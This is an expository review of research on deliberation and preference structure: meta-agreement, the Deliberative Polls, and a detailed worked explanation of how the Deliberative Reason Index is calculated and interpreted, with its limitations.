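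The Texas figures also raise a doubt about the size of the effect. List and colleagues divide by everyone in the sample, and by their definition a person with single-peaked preferences must have a favourite, so anyone without a clear first choice presumably lowers the score. In that poll, the best line fitted 86 people before and 114 after, which is 55% of those with a first choice before and 51% after. The rise may therefore have come mostly from people making up their minds, which is progress of a kind but does not show that they agreed more on the structure of the choice. Counting only people with a first choice also removes the gain in four of the six Texas polls on electricity supply. It leaves most of the gain on the electricity goals, and on revenue sharing in New Haven the share still rises from 57% to 82%.

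List and colleagues also tested whether participants were merely copying politicians. Ten of the issues had enough factual questions to split each sample by how much people knew at the end. The score rose by an average of 0.15 among the better informed and 0.05 among the others. On the three prominent issues, it rose among the better informed and fell among the rest. This suggests that learning matters, although well-informed people may also be better at noticing what their party's politicians want.

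The Australian poll helps explain the falling scores. Before deliberating, most participants' rankings fitted a line that placed a directly elected president between a president appointed by parliament and the Queen. Afterwards, the best-fitting line had the appointed president in the middle. Many of the less informed participants still fitted the old line, so they counted against the new one. The majority winner also changed, from the elected president to the appointed one. Neither the line nor the winner changed among people who were interviewed at first but did not take part, so the weekend probably caused both changes. A falling score can therefore mean that part of a group has moved from one shared view of the issue to another.

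Both before and after deliberation, all thirteen issues had a majority winner rather than a cycle, so the polls cannot show that deliberation removes cycles. For that step, List and colleagues rely on theory and simulations. They generated a million random sets of rankings and found that a majority winner was more likely when the score was higher. Several researchers they cite think that cycles are rare in practice. If so, protection against them may matter less than the other benefit List and colleagues claim, that people can see the winning option as a compromise between two ends of a scale they all recognise.

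### The New Haven experiment

Participants in a Deliberative Poll read briefing papers and talk to their families for weeks before they meet, so a change between the first interview and the last may not come from the weekend's discussion. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues used the New Haven poll of March 2002 to separate the effects of the discussion from those of the earlier preparation. Two of List and colleagues' thirteen issues come from the same poll, so the experiment is further evidence about what caused those results but does not independently confirm them.

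The researchers interviewed 1,032 people from New Haven and its surrounding towns, and 133 attended. They randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and another eight to discuss them in the reverse order. Everyone answered the questions between the two sessions, when each half had discussed only one issue, and again on Sunday after a joint session on both. For revenue sharing, the score changed as follows.

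| | First interview to Saturday midday | Saturday midday to Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first | +0.21 | −0.02 |
| Discussed the airport first | +0.07 | +0.21 |

In each half of the sample, most of the gain came in the period when it discussed revenue sharing. This is good evidence that the organised discussion, with its expert panels, produced most of the gain. On the airport, the score rose only from 0.77 to 0.81, and the order of discussion made little difference. Farrar and colleagues think this is because the airport was already a salient issue. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about expanding the airport and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

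The halves had only 64 and 68 members. The researchers thought chance was unlikely to explain the result, but they did not claim statistical significance because they did not know the score's sampling distribution. With only two issues, it is also hard to be sure that salience explains the contrast. Revenue sharing had four options and the airport had three, so the revenue-sharing score had more room to rise.

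### What agreement on a dimension requires

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that deliberation may bring preferences closer to being single-peaked, but they doubt that meta-agreement is a good explanation of how this happens or a good thing to aim for. They go through List's three steps and examine what each one assumes.

Niemeyer and Dryzek start from Jonathan Aldred's objection that people can agree on what matters without having single-peaked preferences. Two people may agree that hair colour is what matters, but colours have no natural order. Hair length does have one, but someone may still like very short and very long hair and dislike everything in between. For the Bloomfield options, Niemeyer and Dryzek give the example of someone who ranks closing the track first and sealing it with bitumen second, which is not single-peaked when the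 options are ordered by vehicle access. This person could sensibly think, for instance, that a rough track washes soil onto the reef and that either closing or sealing it would stop this. The original juror 3, who ranked bitumen first, closure second and stabilising third, could have reasoned in the same way.

In the first step, people settle on a dimension, which Ottonelli and Porello point out must have two ends that people can defend. If everyone agreed that productivity was what mattered, and agreed on which policies were productive, they would all rank the policies identically. They can disagree along a line only if some have a respectable reason to want the other end, such as fairness. They must therefore agree on two values and agree that the two are opposed.

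The second step puts the options in order. For productivity and fairness to form a single line, one policy must be more productive than another exactly when it is less fair. Ottonelli and Porello infer that everyone must mean the same thing by both words and hold the same beliefs about what each policy will do. Much political argument is about such beliefs. For example, people who all want better schools disagree about which policy would improve them.

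In the third step, each person ranks the options by distance from a favourite. Anyone who accepts the first two steps but ranks the options differently counts as irrational. Ottonelli and Porello object that a group cannot know whether it has agreed on a dimension until it sees the rankings. Until then, it knows only that its members have been using the same words. When someone's ranking does not fit, the natural conclusion is that they meant something different by those words. If juror 3 had nodded when the others said the issue was access, it would be unfair to call her irrational for worrying about mud.

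They conclude that meta-agreement may be harder to reach than agreement on what to do, and that it leaves less room for pluralism than its defenders suppose. On the first point, feminists who support abortion rights might back a ban on a particular practice because they think it unsafe, alongside opponents of abortion whose reasons they reject. The two sides agree on the policy but disagree about what the issue is. On the second, a libertarian and a feminist who emphasises the differences between the sexes may both defend gender equality but judge mandatory maternity leave in opposite ways, because each has a different idea of equality. Meta-agreement would require them to settle on one meaning. It would also turn values that are merely different into opposites, with everyone placed somewhere between them.

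The second step seems to demand less than Ottonelli and Porello say. People need only put the options in the same order, and they can do that while disagreeing about meanings and facts. Two people may dispute how much cleaner gas is than coal, or whether "clean" should cover methane leaks, and both still place gas between coal and wind. Their first conclusion is also a claim about what is possible, and the Deliberative Polls give some evidence against it, since first choices spread out while the fit to a line improved. The polls do not refute Ottonelli and Porello, though, because List and colleagues measured rankings, and a good fit does not prove that people had the same dimension in mind.

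Their worry about neutrality seems stronger. In the three-juror example, the cycle disappears if any one juror swaps their second and third choices, but each juror's swap produces a different winner.

| Juror who changes | New ranking | Middle of the line | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Close, bitumen, stabilise | Bitumen | Bitumen |
| Juror 2 | Stabilise, close, bitumen | Close | Close |
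| Juror 3 | Bitumen, stabilise, close | Stabilise | Stabilise |

The outcome depends on whose way of seeing the options changes. Agreeing on a dimension looks purely procedural because all three jurors keep their favourite in every case. But if a facilitator persuades the group that the issue is really about access, stabilising wins, whereas another option would win if the issue were described differently.

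This idea is also in some tension with the wider notion of meta-consensus. A group that accepts more values as legitimate can compare the options on more dimensions, so its members' rankings may be harder to fit to one line. Juror 3's concern about soil, which causes the cycle, is the sort of consideration that normative meta-consensus should accept as legitimate. Niemeyer and Dryzek avoid part of the problem by treating single-peaked preferences as only one form that preference meta-consensus can take.

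### Simulated deliberation

The connection between deliberation and coherent voting may also depend on how people respond to each other. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revise their rankings as they deliberate. Members could rank options as equal, as many participants in the Deliberative Polls did. The researchers argue that single-peaked preferences are then not enough for a coherent group ranking. Single-plateaued preferences, which let a person have several equally good favourites side by side on the line, with the other options getting worse on either side, are enough.

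In the simulations, deliberation tended to bring groups closer to this condition, but when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to create incoherent group preferences. Neither result depended on whether the members reached meta-agreement. This is a problem for the usual account, in which deliberation helps by producing meta-agreement. How far these results apply to real groups depends on whether people revise their rankings in a similar way to the simulated members.

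Sahrani (2025), in the University of Amsterdam master's thesis *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, replicated some of these results but objected that the simulated members never discuss what the issue is about. Sahrani built a model in which they do, revising both their own preferences and their beliefs about where candidates stand on several policies, and giving more weight to the people they trust. This discussion reduced cycles and brought preferences closer to being single-peaked, as List's account predicts.

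Sahrani calibrated the model on data from America in One Room, a deliberative experiment with American voters, and the model reproduced some of the observed changes of opinion. It fitted them better when trust depended on ego than on knowledge, and Sahrani concludes that well-informed people are not necessarily more persuasive. This gives some reason to doubt that a group will adopt the dimension its best-informed members have worked out, though the evidence comes from one thesis and one data set.

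## How the Deliberative Reason Index is calculated

List and colleagues measured how well people's rankings fitted a single line, but rankings alone could not show whether people shared the same reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) combines reasons and rankings. Researchers ask the members of a group about their considerations and preferences, work out how far each pair agrees on the considerations and how far on the preferences, and score the group by how closely the two levels of agreement match. A perfect match scores 1. Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri explain the method in *Deliberative reason index* (2022), a chapter in *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy*, edited by Ercan, Asenbaum and colleagues (2022).

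### The survey

Researchers begin by collecting statements about the issue from public debate. Niemeyer and colleagues use around 20 to 40, although the Bloomfield survey had 42. The statements cover values, beliefs about the world, attitudes such as trust in scientists, and experience, such as knowing what it is like to live with a disability. The Bloomfield jurors, for example, were asked how far they agreed that tourism was the most important use of the track, that there was no reason to think the rainforest was under threat, and that they did not care what happened to the track.

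A consideration that is missing from the list of statements cannot affect the score. Niemeyer and Veri want the statements to reflect the range of considerations that people in the debate regard as relevant, which they call the working meta-consensus. Researchers therefore estimate the meta-consensus before they calculate the score, when they choose the statements.

Participants can rate each statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, or sort the statements, on cards or online, into as many as eleven columns running from "most disagree" to "most agree". Most of the studies that Niemeyer and Veri report used both methods, with the ratings as a starting point for the sorting, and they say that sorting gives better data. One advantage of sorting is that someone who agrees with nearly everything has to decide which statements she agrees with most, whereas she could give many of them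 the same rating.

Each participant then ranks a set of options, usually five to ten, that an authority could carry out. In some forums the organisers fix the options in advance, and in others the participants help write them.

Participants answer the survey before and after deliberating, and they answer in private, so nobody gains socially by pretending to agree. Ideally, a control group answers the same survey twice without deliberating, because opinions may also shift for reasons unrelated to the forum.

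### Correlating people instead of questions

To calculate the DRI, researchers correlate participants with each other, rather than correlating questions as survey researchers often do. For each pair of participants, they calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two people's responses to all the statements, then do the same for the options. This gives each pair two numbers, one for agreement on considerations and one for agreement on preferences. Twelve participants make 66 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

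The short formula for Spearman's correlation works only when there are no ties, and ratings produce many ties. Researchers therefore give tied statements the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result depends only on the order in which each person places the statements. If one person rates three statements 5, 4 and 3 and another rates them 3, 2 and 1, their correlation is 1, even though the second person rejects a statement that the first rather likes. If a person gives every statement the same rating, the correlation is undefined because that person's ranks do not vary.

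Researchers then plot each pair as a dot, with agreement on considerations on the horizontal axis and agreement on preferences on the vertical axis. Both axes run from −1 to 1. The two values are equal along a diagonal called the 1:1 line. A pair on this line is perfectly consistent, whether the two people agree or disagree about everything. Pairs below the line agree more on considerations than on preferences. Anna and Ben, who both wanted to leave the shared yard alone for unrelated reasons, would be above it.

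A pair's inconsistency is the shortest distance from its dot to the line. If the dot is at (*x*, *y*), the nearest point on the line has both coordinates equal to the average of *x* and *y*. That point is half the gap between *x* and *y* away horizontally and the same amount vertically, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance is |*x* − *y*| / √2. For example, a pair with a correlation of 0.5 on considerations and −0.3 on preferences has a gap of 0.8 and a distance of about 0.57.

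### From distances to a score

Niemeyer and Veri average these distances for each person, over all the pairs that include that person. They then convert the average, *D*, to a score with the formula

individual DRI = (λ − 2*D*) / λ

where λ (lambda) stands for the largest average distance that they think a group can have, about 0.71, or √2/2, for large groups. The group's DRI is the average of the individual scores.

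Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, a paper on deliberation among language models, gives the group score in one line:

DRI = 1 − 2 × the mean, over all pairs, of |*r*(considerations) − *r*(preferences)|

The two methods give the same result when λ is √2/2. The distance is the gap divided by √2, so dividing twice the distance by √2/2 gives twice the gap, and the square roots cancel. Skipping the individual scores doesn't change the result either, because everyone belongs to the same number of pairs and each pair counts towards two people's scores. An average gap of 0 gives a score of 1, a gap of 0.5 gives 0, and a gap of 1 gives −1.

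The vertical bars in the formula mean that a gap counts the same in either direction. Flechtner explains that positive and negative gaps would otherwise cancel out, and a group with half its pairs far above the line and half far below it would look consistent. But this means the score doesn't show which side of the line the pairs are on. The Bloomfield jurors' average crossed the line during deliberation. Beforehand, they agreed more on considerations (0.45 on average) than on preferences (0.13), and afterwards they agreed more on preferences (0.72) than on considerations (0.52). Their final score was 0.49, which corresponds to an average gap of about 0.26. Since the two final averages differ by 0.20, roughly nine-tenths of the remaining inconsistency must come from pairs who agreed more on what to do about the road than on why.

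### A worked example

Imagine three residents, Alma, Bruno and Carla, who rank the five Bloomfield options, with 1 for the best.

| Option | Alma | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay bitumen | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Upgrade with gravel | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Stabilise steep slopes | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave as it is | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Close the road | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Alma's and Bruno's ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the correlation between the two rankings is 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. Carla's correlation with each of the others is −0.3, because the squares add up to 26 in both cases. Now suppose that all three also sort a set of statements before and after a discussion, and that nobody's ranking of the options changes.

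| Pair | Preferences | Considerations before | Gap before | Considerations after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma and Bruno | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Alma and Carla | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bruno and Carla | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Before the discussion, the average gap is 1.7/3, or 0.57, and the group's DRI is −0.13. Alma and Bruno each have one gap of 0.1 and one of 0.8, so their individual scores are both 0.10. Carla has two gaps of 0.8, so her score is −0.60. After the discussion, every gap is 0.1, and all three individual scores and the group score are 0.80.

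No ranking has changed, and average agreement on considerations has fallen from 0.60 to 0.13. The score has still risen, because Carla's views on the considerations now differ from the others' about as much as her ranking does. Before, she accepted much of what they said about the road while wanting the opposite outcome. Niemeyer and colleagues would count this as progress, because they think clarifying a disagreement is as valuable as resolving it. However, the numbers would be the same if Carla had merely found reasons for a ranking she had already settled on.

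The group could also have reached 0.80 by moving closer together. Suppose Carla's considerations don't change and still correlate at 0.5 with each of the others', but she comes to rank the gravel upgrade first, followed by stabilising the slopes, bitumen, closure and leaving the road alone. Her preference correlation with both Alma and Bruno is now 0.6, so every gap is again 0.1 and the DRI is 0.80, with nothing added for the greater agreement.

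An individual DRI describes how a person's answers relate to everyone else's and is a poor guide to how well that person reasons. In the example, Alma and Bruno each went from 0.10 to 0.80, but Carla's changes alone could produce these figures, even if Alma and Bruno kept all their answers the same. The same effect is visible in Niemeyer and Veri's plot of four real Bloomfield jurors before deliberation. Three agreed fairly well on both considerations and preferences. The fourth shared many of their considerations but ranked the options very differently, which pulled the score for all four slightly below 0.

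With only three people, even a score of 0.80 may be luck. The *deliberr* package for the statistical language R (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) includes a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times (10,000 by default) and reports how often the shuffled group scores at least as high as the real one. Presumably it shuffles the data by reassigning rankings among the participants. There are six ways to assign three rankings to Alma, Bruno and Carla. Two of them leave Carla with her own ranking and produce a DRI of 0.80, and the other four produce −0.40. The real score would therefore occur by chance a third of the time.

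### Differences between the published versions

In a footnote, Niemeyer and Veri conclude that λ is smaller in small groups. In their example, two people who agree completely on considerations but have a correlation of 0 on preferences have a distance of 0.71. Adding a third person who is consistent with one of them but not the other lowers the average distance to 0.47. If λ were 0.47 instead of 0.71, the score for Alma, Bruno and Carla would rise from −0.70 to 0.70 instead of from −0.13 to 0.80.

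The footnote seems to be mistaken, because a small group can be more inconsistent than this. Take the three jurors from the voting cycle, who ranked closing, stabilising and bitumen in three rotating orders. The preference correlation of each pair is −0.5. If the three had sorted the statements identically, every gap would be 1.5, the average distance would be 1.06, and Flechtner's formula would give a DRI of −2. Flechtner gives the scale as −1 to 1, but the lowest possible score for a group of *n* people is −1 − 2/(*n* − 1). That is −1.5 for five people and about −1.18 for twelve, and it approaches −1 as the group grows. The difference hardly matters for a citizens' assembly, since Niemeyer and Veri report that most real scores are above 0. It could matter for very small groups, where a few inconsistent pairs can lower the score a lot.

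The published scores for the Bloomfield jury also differ. Niemeyer and Veri give −0.02 before deliberation and Niemeyer and colleagues give −0.07, but both give 0.49 afterwards. A smaller λ cannot explain this, because any value that lowered the first score to −0.07 would also have lowered the second to about 0.47. The data may differ slightly, since Umbelino and Veri describe the data set that Niemeyer and colleagues published as an alternative version of the one in their package. The discrepancy is small compared with the rise of about half a point, but it is a reason not to read much into the second decimal place.

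A correction for unrelated answers would make a larger difference. If two people's correlation is 0 on both considerations and preferences, their gap is 0, and they count as perfectly consistent, like two people who agree about everything. Neither Flechtner's formula nor the steps that Niemeyer and Veri describe include a correction for such pairs. Umbelino and Veri's package offers both an "original" and an "adjusted" formula and uses the adjusted one by default. Their manual does not define the adjustment, so it is unclear whether it concerns these pairs. Scores from the package and from the printed formula may not be comparable unless both use the same version.

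Comparing scores from different forums is risky even when the formula is the same. Niemeyer and colleagues regard scores as strictly comparable only if they come from the same survey, and they adjust for this statistically when they combine forums. One reason is that a small difference between two rankings lowers their correlation more when there are fewer options, so small differences of taste tend to produce larger gaps in forums with few options.

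### Coherence and integration

Niemeyer and colleagues argue that good deliberation brings pairs closer to the line because people who deliberate well build a shared "representational framework", a common picture of what the issue involves and what each action would lead to. *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019), a working paper on the same method, describes this framework as a network of "if-then" links from considerations to preferences, which people may follow without being able to spell it out. On the Bloomfield Track, one link might be that if a better road would bring housing into the rainforest, then anyone who cares most about the forest should oppose the road. When people use the same links, their level of agreement on preferences should roughly match their level of agreement on considerations.

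Niemeyer and colleagues expect such a framework to have two qualities. One is coherence, an idea they take from the philosopher Donald Davidson. People's claims should fit with what the group understands about the world and about the speaker. In their example, an environmentalist whom the group trusts says she supports nuclear power. This puzzles the others, who assumed that environmentalists oppose it because of the risks. She explains that she now thinks climate change is the greater danger. The group can accept her explanation and revise its understanding of the issue, or challenge her estimate of the risks. Either way, the others now know which consideration her preference depends on, and people who weigh the two risks differently should differ to a similar degree in their support for nuclear power.

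The framework also changes as facts become clearer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people favoured letting the virus spread because they saw public health and the economy as a trade-off and did not expect an effective vaccine soon. Niemeyer and Veri point out that this argument would weaken if evidence showed that the economy depends on people feeling safe, or if a vaccine arrived. Someone who accepted the new evidence but kept the same preference would then need to give the group another reason for it.

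The other quality is integration, for which Niemeyer and colleagues cite the philosopher Cheryl Misak. It requires people to take every relevant consideration into account, including those against their preferred option. Their example is drug addiction. One set of considerations, about addictive personalities and individual health, favours decriminalisation and social support. Another, about suppliers' profits, favours changing the incentives for suppliers and users. In a group that has integrated both sets, each person's support for a package of policies should be in proportion to how far they accept the considerations behind it.

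The index can detect a lack of integration because each statement has the same weight in the correlation. A juror whose ranking rests on two of the 42 Bloomfield statements may agree with another juror on the remaining 40 and still rank the options in the opposite order. Their correlation is then high on considerations and low on preferences, which puts the pair far below the line. Niemeyer and Veri think the campaigners' symbolic claims had divided the jurors in this way before they met. On their reading, deliberation changed preferences much more than considerations because the jurors began to take all the considerations into account.

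Niemeyer and colleagues accept that the index cannot always distinguish coherence from integration. A group near 0 may contain people who reason coherently from their own side's concerns and ignore everything else. The index also weights all statements equally, which is a substantial assumption. A juror might examine all 42 statements and conclude that two of them are enough to decide the issue, and her answers would look like those of someone who had never thought about the other 40.

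In 1964 Philip Converse described an older measure, "constraint", which is the degree to which a person's opinion on one subject predicts that person's opinion on another, as when support for lower taxes goes with support for lower spending. Constraint concerns the structure of a single person's beliefs, whereas the DRI concerns structure across people and can't be calculated for one person alone. A group could have a low DRI even if each member's beliefs were tightly organised around a different principle.

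Flechtner describes the DRI as a measure of meta-consensus, meaning a shared understanding of how considerations lead to preferences. For Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), people reach a meta-consensus on values when they accept one another's values as legitimate, which the survey does not measure. Carla could reject a statement about residents' access because she thinks it matters less than the forest, or because she thinks nobody should be allowed to raise it, and her answer would be the same. The score measures intersubjective consistency, and any conclusion about meta-consensus drawn from it depends on the theory that connects the two.

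### Reasoning as a group activity

The theory also has to explain why people would reason better together than alone. Niemeyer and colleagues were responding to sceptics such as the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who hold that ordinary citizens lack the time and ability for much political thought. Their response draws on the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who also think people reason poorly alone but explain it differently. Mercier and Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for conversation, so that people could persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. A person thinking alone mostly finds support for what she already believes, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. This does less harm in a discussion, because other people aren't attached to her conclusion and will point out its weaknesses. To convince them, she has to find reasons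 that make sense from their point of view.

On this account, experiments that test people alone on abstract questions underestimate them. Trust also matters in this account, because people can often believe someone they trust without hearing an argument. They need arguments most when a claim conflicts with what they already think and they are unsure about the speaker. The group in the nuclear power example trusts the environmentalist, but still needs her explanation because her claim conflicts with what they expected of her.

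This supports studying groups, but it does not lead directly to the DRI. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that bad arguments will lose force when people who disagree discuss them. For the score to rise, participants must also come to connect considerations with preferences in a similar way, and they could become much better at spotting each other's bad arguments without this happening. Two jurors might drop several weak claims about the reef and still disagree about whether a small risk to it should outweigh a large benefit to residents. Niemeyer and colleagues fill this gap with the shared framework, so the evidence that reasoning works best in groups supports the index only to the extent that the framework exists.

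Niemeyer and colleagues distinguish deliberative reasoning, which is what people do in the discussion, from deliberative reason, the pattern in their answers. The DRI measures only the pattern, so researchers can calculate it for people who have never met. They expect to find some deliberative reason in ordinary public life, since people also hear arguments from family, newspapers and politicians. They therefore compare scores before and after a forum and give little weight to a single score. They also suggest scoring the same discussions with the Discourse Quality Index to find out whether groups that score well on it also end up with more consistent answers.

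## What a high or low score can mean

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) describes a pattern in people's answers, so readers have to work out what could have produced a given score. One way is to invent groups whose situation we know and calculate their scores. This table does that for invented groups only, with no data from real forums. It uses the formula as Flechtner prints it, which is 1 minus twice the average gap between a pair's two correlations.

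| Invented group | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on preferences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives identical answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two camps, opposed on every statement and every option | 1 within a camp, −1 across | 1 within a camp, −1 across | 1 |
| Three people in a voting cycle who disagree just as much about considerations | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone answers at random (30 statements, five options) | 0 on average | 0 on average | about 0.11 |
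| Two people with identical considerations and opposite rankings | 1 | −1 | −3 |

### Groups that score 1

People who give identical answers score 1 whatever they believe, so a group whose members all accept the same conspiracy theory and want the same thing done about it gets a perfect score. Niemeyer and colleagues think that taking all relevant considerations into account helps a group get rid of such theories. That may well be true of a varied group, but a high score can't confirm it, because they designed the measure to involve no judgement of people's conclusions. They describe perfect agreement on both considerations and preferences as a rare case that deliberators shouldn't aim for.

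In an earlier version of the measure, from 2007, Niemeyer and Dryzek plotted the same dots, one for each pair, but fitted a regression line to them and used the strength of the correlation as the indicator. The correlation works badly when people agree, because the dots bunch together and leave no slope to find. After the Bloomfield jury had deliberated, the nine jurors closest to the Preservationist position agreed far more than before, yet the correlation among their pairs stayed at 0.26. Niemeyer and Dryzek acknowledged this weakness in a footnote. The later measure avoids this problem by using each pair's distance from a fixed line, but agreement alone now brings a high score, however people came to agree.

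Identical answers also show very little about how people get from reasons to choices. If people don't differ on the considerations, there is no way to observe whether such differences would lead to matching differences over the options. Flechtner therefore reports how far apart a group's answers are alongside the group's score. This matters most for groups of language models, whose answers tend to be much alike.

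The two camps are a more awkward case. Suppose six residents have memorized one party's leaflet and six others have memorized the other party's, and each leaflet contains a list of claims and a ranking of the options. Each camp rejects all of the other's claims and ranks the options in the opposite order. All 66 pairs of residents then lie exactly on the 1:1 line and the twelve together score 1, although nobody has listened to anybody else. Their disagreement does make sense, in that anyone who knew a resident's claims could predict the ranking, but the leaflet writers made that connection.

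The three people in a voting cycle score 1 because their reasons fit their rankings, even though every option still loses to another.

### What chance alone produces

Under the printed formula, the score for random answers depends on the length of the survey, so a group whose rankings have nothing to do with its reasons will not necessarily score 0.

If two people rank *m* statements at random, the correlation between their rankings is 0 on average and has a variance of 1/(*m* − 1). For *k* options the variance is 1/(*k* − 1). The two correlations are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances. With 30 statements and five options, this is 1/29 + 1/4, or 0.284, and the standard deviation is 0.53. If the difference were normally distributed, its average absolute value would be 0.80 standard deviations, or 0.43. The score is 1 minus twice the absolute difference,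 so the expected score would be about 0.15. But correlations between rankings of only five options don't follow a normal distribution very closely, and calculating from all 120 possible orders lowers the figure to 0.11. With eight options, the normal approximation gives 0.33 and the more accurate figure is about 0.32.

| Options (with 30 statements) | Expected score for random answers |
|---|---|
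| 3 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.38 |

Random answers score better with more options because two long random rankings rarely correlate strongly in either direction. Most pairs of people therefore fall near the centre of the plot, which lies on the 1:1 line. Adding people doesn't correct this, because the expected gap is the same for every pair. It only makes the group's average gap likely to be closer to that expected value.

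The Bloomfield jurors' rankings before deliberation seem to have looked random, but it is a coincidence of this survey that chance gives a score so close to 0. Niemeyer and colleagues write that the jurors' dots resembled a random pattern from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates many sets of random data, and that the score therefore approached 0. Wholly random answers to the survey, with its 42 statements and five options, would score about 0.13 on average. But the jurors' considerations were far from random, since they correlated at 0.45 on average, as Niemeyer and colleagues point out. If every pair agreed that much on the considerations and then ranked the options at random, the expected score would be about −0.11. The jury's actual score was −0.07 in one publication and −0.02 in another, both between 0.13 and −0.11 but nearer −0.11.

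The permutation test in Umbelino and Veri's R package also reports the average score of the shuffled groups, which is a better baseline for comparison. Researchers could subtract this average from the group's score, as Cohen's kappa does with chance agreement between coders. The older regression measure doesn't need this correction, because its expected value for random answers is 0. But it fails near consensus, where the newer measure works, so there is a good case for reporting both.

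### The choice of statements and options

Two people who agree about every consideration but rank the options in opposite orders score −3. Niemeyer and colleagues say that a strongly negative score would suggest something extreme, such as wilful sectarianism in which people draw opposite conclusions from the same considerations. A low score can mean that people reason badly together, or that the researchers left out the consideration that divides them. Suppose two of the households that share a yard agree on everything in the survey about parking, play and vegetables, but one is moving out in June and would like to avoid the building work until then. If no statement mentions how long people expect to stay, the two households will appear to have the same reasons and opposite conclusions.

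Statements that everyone accepts or rejects can also lower the score. In the example of the two camps with leaflets, adding enough statements on which all twelve residents agree raises the correlation between members of opposite camps from −1 to 0. The two camps' rankings are still opposite, so each of the 36 pairs that cross the camps now has a gap of 1, and the group's score drops from 1 to −0.09 even though no resident has changed their mind about anything.

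One Bloomfield statement proposed fixing the problems in the Daintree for now because "the future will take care of itself", and another declared no interest in the fate of the track. People who give four days to a citizens' jury will mostly reject both, which raises their agreement on considerations but has little bearing on whether to lay gravel. Niemeyer and colleagues read the jury's low starting score as a sign that campaigners had divided people whose underlying views agreed. That may be correct, but some of the underlying agreement could come from statements like these. Recalculating the score without the statements that nearly everyone sorted alike would show how much it depends on them.

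The method is also in tension with the theory behind it. Niemeyer and colleagues hold that what counts as relevant "should itself be determined in deliberation", yet researchers write the statements before deliberation and must keep the same list afterwards to compare the two scores. The Bloomfield jurors' discovery of an inland route, for example, could affect the score only through statements that happened to touch on it. The researchers draw the statements from public debate, which makes serious omissions less likely but favours considerations that are already familiar.

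Umbelino and Veri's package can calculate Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic that shows how closely people's answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. It may help identify a muddled survey, but it can't show that a statement is missing.

The list of options matters at least as much, because it is so short. With five options, the correlation between two rankings can only move in steps of 0.1. With three, it must be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so two people whose considerations are unrelated have a gap of at least 0.5 however carefully they think. In the Bloomfield data, the correlation between the jurors' agreement on considerations and their agreement on rankings was 0.75 after deliberation. When Niemeyer and Dryzek reduced the five options to two, closing the road or keeping it in some form, the figure fell to 0.33. They concluded that the amount of vehicle access still mattered to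 the jurors, even though the main choice had become whether to close the road. The drop also shows that the same people, with the same reasons, can look much more or less consistent depending on how finely the organisers divide up the choice.

This complicates comparisons across topics. Niemeyer and colleagues use a statistical model that gives each forum its own starting level and then looks at the change. This is sensible, and it removes most of the difference in what chance would produce. But surveys still leave different amounts of room for improvement. The chance score is 0.89 below 1 with five options and 0.68 below 1 with eight, so equal rises don't represent equal progress. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute an average rise of 0.113 to taking part in deliberation, and call it substantial because most scores lie between 0 and 1. That rise is about half the difference that chance alone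 makes between a survey with five options and one with eight. Comparing forums by their raw scores is therefore unwise, even when both scores come from careful studies.

### Does the index measure meta-consensus?

Published descriptions differ on what the index measures. Flechtner treats it as a measure of meta-consensus. According to the abstract of *Deliberative reason index*, the index captures how far a group moves towards a shared understanding of the issue and takes all relevant considerations seriously. In 2007, however, Niemeyer and Dryzek treated meta-consensus and intersubjective consistency as two outcomes. They thought meta-consensus left open "all sorts of outcomes", so they added consistency as a test of how people got from reasons to a choice.

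They also gathered separate evidence for each. For meta-consensus they relied mainly on what jurors said, but they also counted how many rankings fitted a single line. That count need not move with the DRI. Nine of the twelve jurors fitted the line that orders the options by vehicle access before deliberating and ten did so afterwards, a rise of one person, while the DRI climbed by about half a point. (Ten jurors also came to fit two other lines, which only two or three had fitted before, so the jury's preferences did gain some structure.)

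Niemeyer and Dryzek expected high consistency to be possible only where there is strong meta-consensus. They tried to check this by leaving out the two jurors whose final rankings did not fit the access line, and the correlation between considerations and preferences rose from 0.75 to 0.85. They admitted that a jury of twelve is too small for this to be conclusive. The example of the two camps with their leaflets shows that high consistency doesn't require strong meta-consensus, since each camp could think that the other's concerns have no place in the debate and the score would still be 1.

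The DRI survey doesn't measure whether participants think a statement deserves a hearing, so it could miss an achievement like that of the Colorado group on HIV and AIDS, one of the best examples of normative meta-consensus in this literature. At the start, the group's gay activists and fundamentalist Christians would probably have disagreed about most considerations and most policies, which would have given them a fairly high score. Their achievement was to accept that both sides' values would enter into policy. If their private rankings of policies had then moved towards the joint recommendations while their values stayed opposed, they would have agreed more on preferences than on considerations, and the score would have fallen. If they had kept ranking their own side's policies first, the score would hardly have changed.

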